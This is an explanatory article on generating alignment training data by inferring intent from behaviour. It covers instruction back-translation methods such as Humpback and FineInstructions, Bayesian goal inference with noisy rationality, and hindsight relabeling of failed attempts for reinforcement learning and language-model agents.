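# Inferring Intent from Behavior to Generate Alignment Training Data

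## What does it mean to infer intent from behavior?

Inferring intent from behavior means working out what someone was trying to do from a record of what they did. Psychologists study how people do this, and roboticists build machines that do it to help a person who has not specified the task. Developers of language models also use it to create training data. A model learns to follow instructions from examples that pair an instruction with a good response. A developer who has only the response, such as a web page or a recording of someone using a website, can have a model guess the instruction and then train on the pair.

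### Plenty of behavior, few instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, which is different from learning to do what a user asks. Given a question, the model may produce four more questions, because a page that opens with a question may well continue that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls the next-token objective "misaligned" for this reason. The researchers first applied instruction tuning to OpenAI's GPT-3, training it further on instructions paired with good responses. A team of 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, wrote the responses for a dataset of about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors also ranked model outputs for a second stage of training. After both stages, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion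 parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Thirteen thousand examples is very little compared with the text used in a model's first stage of training, and each one takes a person time to produce. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists problems with the existing collections. Many hold only a few thousand examples. Others use a small number of templates to turn academic language exercises into instructions, and the results look little like what users ask. Stronger models can write instruction-answer pairs in bulk, but a model trained on them tends to pick up the stronger model's style more than its ability. Patel and colleagues instead made over a billion pairs from ordinary documents, with answers taken mostly from excerpts of the text.

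Labeled recordings of computer use are also scarce, while unlabeled ones are plentiful. To make a labeled recording, someone has to think up a task, carry it out and check the result. Mind2Web, a widely used collection of web tasks, has 2,350 of them, and *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song et al., 2025) describes datasets of this sort as narrow, static and costly to annotate. But people record their screens all the time. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu et al., 2026) started from the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos, kept 4.16 million videos, and extracted 12.7 million trajectories, each a sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted 1.52 million interaction steps from 39,000 videos with no manual annotation. Employers also hold such records. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*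 (2026) reports that Meta gathered data on its employees' computer activity for AI training, then suspended the programme after workers protested and an internal leak exposed what it had collected. A tutorial video at least has a title and usually a narrator. Most recordings of ordinary computer use have neither, so they lack the instruction that training data needs to pair with the actions.

In instruction back-translation, a model reads an existing passage and writes the missing half of a training pair, an instruction that the passage would answer well. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from machine translation, where a model translates human-written sentences back into the source language to create pairs. The method assumes that some text on the web would make an excellent answer to some user's instruction, and that a model can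 guess those instructions well enough for the pairs to be worth training on. In the notation of *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), a backward model p(x | y) produces an instruction x from a text y, and a forward model p(y | x) produces the text from the instruction.

Hindsight relabeling takes an attempt at a known goal, usually a failed one, and replaces the goal with something the attempt did achieve. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A learner that registers only the miss learns almost nothing, but the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies this to language model agents. For example, an agent might be asked to find a supplier below a price cap, search seven, and return one that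 is slightly too expensive. It failed the task, but it carried out a complete and correct price comparison, which would satisfy a different request.

### Three things an inferred intent can be

Both methods produce a sentence that reads like a statement of what somebody wanted. That sentence could be correct in at least three senses, which an example in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. A recording shows a user booking a table at a sushi restaurant. The user may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi, or any dinner nearby.

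The *intended goal* is what the user was in fact trying to do. It is a fact about the user, and the recording could be the same, tap for tap, whichever of the three it was. (It may also be less definite than this. Berkovitch and colleagues note that real users can have vague goals that change as they go.)

An *achieved goal* is one that the behavior satisfies, whether or not anyone had it in mind. The booking achieves all three candidates, along with many goals that nobody would consider, such as reserving a table somewhere with a six-letter name. Ding's valid hindsight goals are achieved goals. What the agent observed must support everything the new goal implies, and two judge models (models that decide whether a trajectory satisfies an instruction) must each be confident that the trajectory successfully demonstrates it. The definition doesn't refer to the goal the agent was pursuing, which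 was a different one.

The third possibility is an *instruction that merely fits*, meaning a request to which the behavior would be an acceptable response. Back-translation needs only this. Whoever wrote a web page about choosing good sushi was probably not answering a request, so there is no original instruction to recover and the model has to invent one, well or badly. An achieved goal describes an outcome, which can be checked against the final state of the world. An instruction may also specify tone, length or method, and it should be something a person would ask for. Many inferred instructions don't meet that last requirement. "Reserve the seven o'clock table at the fourth restaurant on the list" fits the recording, but no user could have said it before seeing the list. Berkovitch and colleagues found this fault in both models they tested, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For a task like "Read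 recent news about Apple stock", a model might infer a request for one particular article, because the recording showed which article the user opened.

Berkovitch and colleagues also define how such descriptions relate to one another. Task A *satisfies* task B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfills A would also fulfill B, and two descriptions *match* if each satisfies the other. Booking that particular restaurant satisfies both "any sushi" and "any dinner nearby", but neither of them satisfies it. The two broad goals don't satisfy each other either, since a sushi bar across town isn't nearby and a pizzeria around the corner doesn't serve sushi. If the user wanted any sushi and a model guesses "that restaurant", the guess is only a partial match, even though the recording fulfills it completely.

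People misread intent too. In one recording, the user had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels and chose the only one available. It was also the cheapest truck on the page, and both human annotators wrote that the user wanted the cheapest, which fit the behavior but was not the goal.

How much a wrong guess about intent matters depends on what the inference is for. If a developer pairs the sushi recording with the request "book me any sushi", the training example is sound even if the user wanted that exact restaurant, because the booking is a good response to the request. But an assistant that has to help the same user next week, when the restaurant is full, needs to know the user's actual goal to decide whether to look for other sushi, another restaurant nearby, or another evening.

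### Bayes' rule for goals

For the intended goal, the inference has a standard form:

p(goal | actions) ∝ p(actions | goal) × p(goal)

The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with the goal would act this way. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone sees the behavior. To get the posterior on the left, one multiplies the two for every candidate goal and divides each product by the sum of all the products. Researchers call this calculation inverse planning because it works backward from actions to a goal. Psychologists have tested how closely people's judgments follow it.

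An example with invented numbers shows how the prior and the likelihood can favor different goals. Suppose the neighborhood has 20 restaurants, four of them serving sushi, and the priors are 0.1 for wanting this restaurant, 0.3 for wanting any sushi and 0.6 for wanting any dinner nearby. A user who wants this restaurant is certain to book it, one who wants any sushi books it one time in four, and one who wants any dinner books it one time in 20. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1, 0.075 and 0.03, which normalize to posteriors of about 49%, 37% and 15%. The narrowest goal has the highest posterior despite having the lowest prior, because it made this booking most likely.

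Now suppose the user filtered the list by cuisine before booking. Assume that 5% of people who want this restaurant would do that, since most would type its name, compared with 80% of those who want any sushi and 10% of those who want any dinner. Assume also that, after filtering, users in both of the broader groups pick this restaurant one time in four. The posterior for "any sushi" rises to 75%, and "this restaurant" drops to 6%. The final state is the same in both versions, so the extra information comes entirely from how the user got there.

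The calculation needs a list of candidate goals and a prior over them, which real behavior doesn't provide. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated worlds with a fixed set of goals, such as four colored gems, and gives each goal the same prior. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) doesn't fix the set in advance. A vision-language model proposes explanations for a robot demonstration and approximates human common sense about which are plausible, while a planning program scores how well each one accounts for the movements. In one example, the demonstrator moves a green circle only because it is in the way, but a learner that copied the movements would treat moving the circle as part of the task.

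### Noisy rationality

The likelihood is the harder term, because it takes a theory of how people act on their goals. The simplest theory, that they always do what is best, breaks down on contact with real behavior. A single wasted step would then have probability zero under the true goal and would rule it out for good. The usual repair is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually choose better options and choose worse ones less often the worse they are:

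p(action | goal) = exp(β × U(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × U(other, goal))

Here U is the value of an action to someone with that goal, after costs, and the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this rule with expected costs in place of values, and Zandonati and colleagues apply it to the choice between whole plans.

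A person passes near café A, where stopping would take 1 unit of walking effort, and goes on to café B, which takes 3. Getting the coffee they want is worth 10 units. They may want A's coffee in particular (prior 0.2), B's in particular (0.2), or any coffee at all (0.6). For someone who wants B's coffee, going to B is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and going to A is worth −1, because they walk there without getting the coffee they want. For someone who wants A's, A is worth 9 and B is worth −3. For someone who would take any coffee, A is worth 9 and B is worth 7, so B is only slightly worse.

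With β = 1, a person who wants B's coffee enters B with probability 0.9997, one who wants any coffee does so with probability 0.119, and one who wants A's almost never does. Multiplying these probabilities by the priors gives 0.200, 0.072 and practically zero. The posterior probability that the person wants B's coffee is therefore 0.200 / 0.272, or about 74%. The table shows the same calculation for less reliable choosers.

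| β | Enters B if any coffee will do | Posterior: wanted B's | Posterior: any coffee | Posterior: wanted A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 30% | 59% | 10% |

The visit is the same in every row. At β = 1 the longer walk is strong evidence of a special wish for B's coffee, because a person who didn't care would probably have stopped at A. At β = 0.1 people choose the worse café nearly half the time anyway, so the walk is weak evidence. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior of 20%, and as β increases it approaches certainty. The prior also affects the result (with equal priors the 74% becomes 89%), but changing the assumed rationality alone is enough to reverse which goal is most likely.

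An observer who does not know β can spread belief over several values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow. If the observer starts with equal belief in the table's three values, the posterior for B's coffee is 49%. This reflects the observer's uncertainty about β better than picking one row does. But it still treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, and people sometimes make the worse choice for a reason.

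Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study one such reason, a mistaken belief about how the world works, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They argue that an action that looks poor may be close to optimal given what the person believes. They estimated people's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then used those beliefs to infer goals in other tasks. When 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft to the ground, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The inference from the café visit also depends on belief. Almost anyone who wanted any coffee and thought café A was closed would have gone on to B, so under that belief the posterior for B's coffee drops from 74% to 24% at β = 1.

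## How does instruction back-translation turn text into training examples?

### The idea in machine translation

A machine translation system learns from sentences that exist in two languages, and most languages have far more untranslated text than translated text. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, used untranslated German text to improve an English-to-German system. They had a German-to-English system translate 3.6 million German sentences into English, then trained the English-to-German system on these pairs along with about 4.2 million human-translated ones. The system still learned to produce German written by people, even though a machine had written the English in the new pairs.

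On a 2015 news test, the extra pairs raised the system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.8 to 25.7. Bad back-translations did little harm. When their quality varied by 6 BLEU points, the final system's score varied by only 0.6 to 0.7. Sennrich and colleagues had expected some robustness because the errors are in the input, so the system never learns to write them. But the input must carry some information about the output. Pairing German sentences with an empty placeholder added only 0.4 points, and too many such pairs taught the system to ignore its input.

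In instruction back-translation, the response takes the place of the German text and the instruction takes the place of its English translation. The analogy is loose because a German sentence has a handful of good English translations, while a web page might answer many different requests or answer none of them well. A method that infers instructions therefore also needs a way to remove bad pairs.

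### The Humpback recipe

Li and colleagues at Meta built their model, Humpback, from LLaMA, a family of base models trained only to predict text. They also used 3,200 English seed pairs from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. Human raters had ranked the responses in these pairs highly.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on the seed pairs in both directions, producing a forward model that writes a response to a request and a backward model that predicts the request a text would answer.

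The web text came from ClueWeb, a large crawl of web pages. The researchers split each page at its headers and treated the text under each header as one segment. They kept segments of 600 to 3,000 characters and removed near-duplicates and segments whose headers were empty, in all capitals or plainly navigation links. They sampled 502,133 of the remaining segments, and the backward model wrote an instruction for each.

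In the curation step, the forward model rated every pair from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. A response gets 1 if it is incomplete, off-topic or promotional, 3 if it is helpful but reads like an excerpt from somebody's blog, and 5 if it looks like a perfect answer from an AI assistant. The rubric measures both how well the response fits the instruction and how much it sounds like an assistant, so a page that answers its inferred instruction perfectly can still lose points for being written in the first person.

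The researchers curated the pairs twice. The first forward model was trained only on the seed pairs, so its ratings were crude. They trained a second model on the seed pairs plus the pairs that the first had rated highly, and used it to rate the whole collection again. A threshold of 4.5 left 41,821 pairs, compared with 195,043 at a threshold of 4. The final model was trained on the 41,821 pairs and the 3,200 seed pairs.

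Li and colleagues added a sentence to each example to mark its source, which Sennrich and colleagues had not done when they mixed real and synthetic pairs. In seed examples, Li and colleagues asked for an answer in the style of an AI assistant, and in web examples, for an answer with knowledge from web search. The model could then learn that the two sources call for different styles. Models trained with these sentences, and given both at test time, won 66.5% of comparisons with a reference model, against 60.0% for models trained and tested without them. The standard errors were about 3 points, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger than the 6.5-point difference.

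### One passage, three instructions

Li and colleagues give an example passage that begins with how diamond engagement rings gained popularity in the Art Deco era, when the old European cut was the favorite. It then describes the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts under separate headings. Their backward model wrote the first instruction in the table. The other two are invented to show how the same passage could form a worse training pair.

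| Inferred instruction | How the passage does as a response | What a model could learn from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Good: "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." | On topic and nearly complete | To answer a request for a list with a list and short descriptions |
| Vague: "Tell me about diamonds." | Correct, but covers a small corner of the subject | To pick an arbitrary corner of a broad subject |
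| Wrong: "Which diamond cut is the best value today?" | Doesn't mention prices | To reply with related facts when it has no answer |

All three rows have the same response. Humpback's training objective covered only the response tokens, so the instruction affects training only as the prompt to which the model learns to give that response. The wrong instruction would deserve a 1 on the rubric and the vague one perhaps a 2.

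Even the good instruction doesn't fit its passage perfectly. The passage describes the old European and baguette cuts as popular in the period, but it says only that the emerald cut originated early and took its standardized form in the 1940s. Another printed example, a page advertising sports coaching for people with disabilities, fits its instruction more loosely. The backward model wrote a request from the owner of that business, asking what to include in materials for parents. The page could serve as such material, but it doesn't give advice about what to include.

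### What curation contributed

To see whether curation mattered, Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on growing amounts of data. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. Uncurated pairs did not help, however many the researchers added. Curated pairs gave steady gains up to the full set of about 42,000. Without the seed data, uncurated pairs left the model no better or made it worse, while curated pairs improved it, but no more than seed pairs alone did. Training on curated and seed pairs together worked much better than training on either alone. The seed pairs showed how an assistant should respond, and the web pairs probably added subjects and types of text that the seed pairs lacked.

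The filter that made this difference was not very accurate. One of the researchers labeled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them high quality. The table compares three models' selections with those labels. The last column gives the win rate of a small model trained on 100 of the selected examples.

| Model doing the selecting | Share of its selections that were good | Share of the good pairs it found | Win rate after training |
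|---|---|---|---|
| First forward model | 44% | 9% | 35.7% |
| Second forward model | 52% | 44% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% |

If the second model did as well on the full collection as on this sample, the researcher would have rejected nearly half of the curated pairs. The curated set was still much better than the raw collection, where four in five pairs were poor. The win rates have standard errors of about 3 points, so the gap between the first two rows may be due to chance.

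In 2023 Humpback scored highest among non-distilled LLaMA models (trained without output from a stronger model) on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge responses to 805 prompts. The 65-billion-parameter version beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, compared with 71.8% for Guanaco, trained on 9,000 examples from the same Open Assistant collection, and 62.7% for LIMA, trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples. A version built on Llama 2 reached 87.9%, behind the 92.7% of Meta's own Llama 2 Chat, which had used over a million human annotations. These models are now obsolete, and the result matters mainly as early evidence that inferred instructions could replace a good deal of human writing.

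A preference score doesn't measure accuracy, either. Humpback 65B scored 59.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 54.8% for its base model when neither saw worked examples. But the base model reached 63.4% when given five examples, and on a test of physical common sense Humpback scored 78.9%, down from the base model's 82.8%. One sample answer that Li and colleagues list as an improvement gives the speed of a jogger who covers six miles in 45 minutes as 13.33 miles per hour. The correct speed is 8 miles per hour, and the seed model had answered 4.

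### Rewriting the response

Humpback used unedited web text as its responses, so it depended on finding pages that already read like good answers. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* relaxes that requirement. The researchers took documents from Dolma, an open collection of web text, and inferred and filtered instructions much as Li and colleagues had. They then gave each instruction and its document to Llama-2-70B-chat, a model already trained as an assistant, and had it rewrite the document as a better response.

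They trained Llama 2 models on equal numbers of pairs from each version of the pipeline and measured win rates against text-davinci-003. Li and colleagues' set had 41,800 pairs, slightly too few for the larger comparison.

| Training pairs | 7B model, 12,800 pairs | 70B model, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' curated pairs | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| Dolma, filtered only | 71.7% | 87.4% |
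| Dolma, rewritten only | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting helped more than filtering, and the two together helped most. The advantage over other instruction data was smaller at 7B, where the model trained on Open Orca, a collection of GPT-4 answers to academic language tasks, reached 74.2%.

Some of these gains came from the web pages rather than from Llama-2-70B-chat. To test this, the researchers had that model answer 25,600 of the inferred instructions without the documents. A 70B model trained on those answers won 87.6% of its comparisons, against 90.2% for one trained on rewritten documents. However, the method now needs an existing assistant, a dependence Li and colleagues had avoided, and a rewriting model can introduce facts that the page never contained.

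To compare the quality of the instructions alone, the researchers in the same study discarded the responses in several datasets and had Llama-2-70B-chat answer all the instructions. Models trained on filtered back-translated instructions beat models trained on two sets of instructions that a language model had generated from examples (Alpaca and Self-Instruct). They did worse than models trained on instructions people had typed into ChatGPT, even when the researchers limited those instructions to about the same average length as the back-translated ones.

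*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which a model first answers the inferred instruction from its own knowledge, then revises that draft using the web page. The revised answer combines the draft's natural style with facts from the page.

*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to long answers in the humanities and social sciences, where responses averaged over 1,600 tokens. A one-line instruction leaves most of a long document unexplained, so a model writes instructions that specify the subject, genre, length, main points and structure, in the voice of a particular kind of person. To check each instruction, a model answers it without seeing the document, and a judge model compares that answer with the original. If their main points differ, the method discards the pair. A model then writes the final answer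 with access to the document.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 230,000 pairs at each stage and averaged the results over eight abilities.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.7 |
| Plain instruction inference | 37.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 51.3 |
| Detailed instructions and round-trip check | 55.2 |
| All three steps | 57.8 |
| Official Qwen3-8B assistant | 60.7 |

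Plain inference, with the same documents and the same model writing the instructions, made the base model much worse. This result, on a newer and stronger model, agrees with what Li and colleagues saw with uncurated pairs. The detailed instructions alone can't be credited with the jump from 37.6 to 51.3, because Peng and colleagues also used model-written answers from that stage on. They found raw documents unsuitable as answers. The round-trip check is also flawed, because an instruction that gives away most of the answer will pass it easily.

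### Training without seed pairs

In Humpback, the backward model learned what instructions look like from the 3,200 seed pairs. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to do without seed pairs in *Cycle-Instruct*. They split a collection of text into paragraphs and sorted these by a crude rule that counted any paragraph with a question mark as a question and the rest as answers. A model then rewrote each question paragraph as one clear question and each answer paragraph as a fluent response.

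At this point the questions have no answers and the answers have no questions. Two models, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B, fill the gaps in a loop of four steps:

1. The forward model writes an answer to each question from the corpus.
2. The backward model trains on those pairs, learning to recover the question from the written answer.
3. The backward model writes an instruction for each answer from the corpus.
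4. The forward model trains on those pairs, learning to recover the answer from the written instruction.

Both training steps use the generated text as the input and the corpus text as the target, extending Sennrich and colleagues' arrangement to both directions. The underlying idea, called cycle consistency, is that text passed through one model and back through the other should return close to its original form. An optional filter drops the 5% of pairs that come back most changed.

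Shen and colleagues compared the method with seed-based back-translation given 5%, 10% or 20% of the correct pairs. The scores below are averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | WikiHow articles | Open Assistant dialogue | Dolly | Alpaca-GPT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Best seed-based result | 49.6 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
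| Cycle-Instruct, filtered | 51.1 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| All correct pairs | 51.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 55.0 |

Cycle-Instruct beat the best seed-based result on all four, but the baselines omitted Humpback's curation step, so this isn't a comparison with the full Humpback method. Cycle-Instruct also appeared to beat full supervision on WikiHow. However, the raw articles had no correct instructions, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini write the ones used for the supervised baseline. On Dolly and Alpaca-GPT4, where people or GPT-4 had written the original pairs, full supervision did better than Cycle-Instruct.

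Published examples show that the original instruction is easier to infer from some answers than from others. One answer explains that tin cans can protect seedlings from snails, and the backward model recovered the original question word for word. A harder one, from Dolly, lists seven animals and the number of legs each has. The original instruction asked to classify the animals as two-legged or four-legged. Ordinary back-translation produced a request for a program that prints an animal's number of legs. After two rounds of the loop, Cycle-Instruct produced a request to sort a list of words into nouns and verbs. Shen and colleagues present this as progress because the instruction now asks for a classification, but it is still wrong, since a list of leg counts doesn't sort words into nouns and verbs.

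### Filling in questions that people have asked

Every backward model described so far writes its instructions from scratch, and the comparison with ChatGPT users' messages suggests that real requests are better. Patel and colleagues built FineInstructions, their billion-pair dataset, by starting with real requests and looking for documents that answer them.

The researchers gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction collections. After filtering, a small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing the specific parts with labeled blanks. One template is "what effects does X have?", where X is a medical or psychological condition. Each template has a description of the kind of document that could fill its blanks and answer it.

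An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that related texts lie close together, then matches documents to templates. It makes one vector for the whole document and five for successive regions, so that it can match a long document to questions about its middle as well as its opening. A 3-billion-parameter model fills in the template's blanks and picks out the answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. To save computation, it writes only the first and last few words of a long excerpt, and a program copies everything in between. Finally, a judge model scores the pairs from 1 to 5 and keeps those with at least a 4.

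Patel and colleagues used the result in place of ordinary pretraining. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on two collections, one of 23 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. For each document, they kept as many pairs as fit within the document's length, about three on average, so the models they compared drew on the same documents and saw the same number of tokens.

FineInstructions raised the score on MixEval, a selection of questions from academic tests, from 17.8% with ordinary pretraining to 31.7% on the smaller collection, and from 24.0% to 33.0% on the larger. The best competing ways of converting documents into training text reached 19.8% and 27.1%. On AlpacaEval, the judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the ordinary one in 73.6% and 63.6% of comparisons. With 7 billion parameters, FineInstructions still raised the MixEval score, from 33.0% to 42.6%, but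 did not improve the score on MT-Bench-101, a test of open-ended answers.

It is harder to tell what the models learned better. On the larger collection, most of the MixEval gain came from tests that supply answer options or a passage to read. MMLU scores rose from 28.0% to 45.2%, and scores on DROP, a reading test, rose from 13.6% to 38.0%. Scores on TriviaQA, which mostly requires recalling facts, rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%. Some of the gain may come from early practice with the format, because the ordinary model had never practiced answering instructions and no model in the comparison had ordinary pretraining followed by instruction tuning, the usual way to build an assistant. Models trained on the competing conversions also saw questions and answers but scored lower, which favors the templates, although many of the competing questions made sense only next to the source document.

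Curation mattered much less here than for Humpback. Adding the judge model changed the MixEval score from 30.1% to 31.7% on the smaller collection and from 33.3% to 33.0% on the larger. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, the model trained on judged pairs beat the one trained on unjudged pairs 61.4% of the time with the larger collection but only 46.5% with the smaller. Curation probably mattered less because the earlier steps had already removed many bad pairs. The matching step rejects weak candidates, and the model that fills the templates had been trained on screened examples, including some where the right output was to decline.

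Even when the process starts from a real question, the document may not answer it well. One printed example begins with a mailing-list argument about how often people with diabetes should floss. The pipeline matched the argument to the template about medical conditions and produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer covers gum disease, dry mouth and tooth loss, but none of diabetes's effects on the rest of the body.

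### Other languages, code and released models

Most of this work is in English. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* mentions a parallel project, Kun, that applied back-translation to Chinese text with more detailed scoring and a step to polish the answers. A more common approach for other languages is to write or collect the pairs in English and translate them. For *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote about 200,000 multiple-choice questions from English web texts, then translated them into Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The *Hala Technical Report* (2025) describes about 4.5 million Arabic examples translated from existing English instruction sets. This ordinary translation makes no use of text that Arabic or Korean speakers wrote themselves, so the resulting models train on whatever subjects the English sources covered.

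Code is scarce in the general-purpose collections. Of the billion pairs in FineInstructions, 0.25% concern code, which is still more than two million, and 0.58% concern mathematics. The back-and-forth researchers, whose data also contained little code, suggest taking answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow and rewriting them with a model specialized for code.

Some of these methods come from people close to the developers of major models. Peng did part of the HSS-Synth work as an intern on Alibaba's Qwen team. The experiments compare the resulting model with the official Qwen3-8B, but they don't establish that Qwen's own training used the data. Patel and colleagues cite the reports on two released models, Phi-4 and Kimi K2, as examples of pretraining that includes text written by language models. That category is much broader than inferred instructions, so the citations don't show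 how much back-translated data either model was trained on.

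## How does hindsight relabeling turn failures into demonstrations?

Hindsight relabeling takes a recorded attempt that failed to satisfy its instruction and replaces that instruction with one the attempt did satisfy. Back-translation has no instruction to start from, so it has to invent one. Researchers first relabeled goals that were positions in space, where finding a replacement is trivial. When goals are sentences, most of the effort goes into finding a replacement that accurately describes the attempt and is worth learning.

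### Hindsight experience replay

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The easiest reward to define depends only on whether the task succeeded, but a policy that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained policy flipping bits at random will almost never match the target. A standard learning algorithm could solve the task for at most 13 bits, but with hindsight relabeling it easily solved the task for up to 50.

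The method needs two functions of the state s, a description of the world at one moment:

- The goal test f_g(s) equals 1 if the state satisfies goal g, and 0 otherwise.
- The map m(s) takes any state and returns a goal that the state satisfies.

For the bits, a goal is a target row, and the map returns the current row. For a robot pushing a box, a goal is a target position. The test checks whether the box is close enough to the target, and the map returns the box's current position.

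With these two functions, the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Pick a goal, run the policy, and record every state and action.
2. Store each action with the original goal and the reward it earned.
3. Pick one or more substitute goals, such as m(s) for the final state.
4. Store each action again under each substitute goal, with the reward recomputed.
5. Train the policy on a random sample of everything stored.

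Suppose the row starts at 0000, the target is 1111, and the policy flips the first and third bits before time runs out. Both steps earn −1 under the original goal. If 1010 replaces 1111 as the goal, the second flip reaches it and counts as a success. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, practice on many targets it reached by accident can teach it to reach targets it has never hit.

Changing the goal afterward is valid because the goal influenced which actions the policy chose, but not what those actions did. Flipping the third bit of 1000 gives 1010 whatever the target was. When chance affects the outcome, however, relabeling gives a lucky success the same credit as a skillful one. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by another policy or for another goal.

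Andrychowicz and colleagues tested hindsight relabeling on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The policy learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none without it. Relabeling worked best with four or eight substitute goals for each recorded step, taken from states later in the same attempt. Using more than eight made the results worse, because too little of the training data still had its original goal. Relabeling helped even when the policy had to reach only one fixed goal. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after retraining with noise added to its observations.

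### When the goal is a sentence

No simple formula turns a camera image into "fetch the small blue ball". Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, point out that many states would satisfy "wash up the dishes", and one state can satisfy several goals, as the sushi booking did. Many states also match no instruction worth giving. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) deals with this by treating only the moments when the robot interacts with an object as worth describing.

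The map is unnecessary if the possible goals form a fixed list and each has its own test. Matthews and colleagues wrote 512 such goals for the survival game Craftax, from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. Their network learns about every goal from every step, and training was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. But a fixed list can't cover everything a user might ask an assistant to do.

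*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) used an agent's successes to learn how to relabel its failures. When the agent follows an instruction successfully, the final state and the instruction form a correct pair. After 1,000 successes, a small network trained on these pairs began writing new instructions to match the final states of failed attempts. The agent had to fetch one of ten objects in a simulated room, given a description of its size, shade, color and type. Without relabeling, it succeeded only about 10% of the time after 5 million steps. With perfect labels from a program, it soon reached 40%. It did nearly as well with the learned labels, although only 78% of those labels were correct by the end.

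In a separate test, an agent tolerated even more labeling errors. Cideron and colleagues corrupted each of the four attributes half the time, which left about 6% of instructions entirely correct. The agent still did 80% as well as with perfect labels. The errors mattered less in this task because, on average, fewer than two attributes were enough to identify the right object. The method also needs those first successes, which are hardest to get on the tasks where relabeling would be most useful.

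All these methods describe where an attempt ended, but some instructions specify the route. Someone directing a robot through a building may tell it to pass the sofa and turn left at the stairs, and a robot that reaches the right room another way hasn't followed the directions. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to write an instruction for the whole path, then checks that the instruction matches the path.

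### Early versions for language models

The first application of hindsight relabeling to language models used only two instructions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, gave a model reasoning problems with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A program checked each answer against the known solution. If the answer was wrong, the program changed the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", and the model trained on the answer paired with the new instruction.

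Hindsight relabeling raised the average score of FLAN-T5-large, a small 2022 model, from 27% to 68% on 12 reasoning tasks. Training only on the model's correct answers gave 56%, so the model had learned something from its failures. Ordinary fine-tuning on the known solutions gave 64%. Ten of the 12 tasks were multiple choice, where learning that one option is wrong narrows down the rest. The new instruction is true but carries very little information, because it doesn't describe a task that the wrong answer would have suited.

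*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the original request. Each training instruction contains more than five constraints, such as a length limit, a format or a style. If a response meets all of them except the length limit, the method deletes that limit from the instruction and counts the response as a success. A program checks constraints like length, and a judge model checks those like style. The model writes six responses to each instruction, and the method replays two of the failures. It favors varied responses early in training and those that met most of the constraints later.

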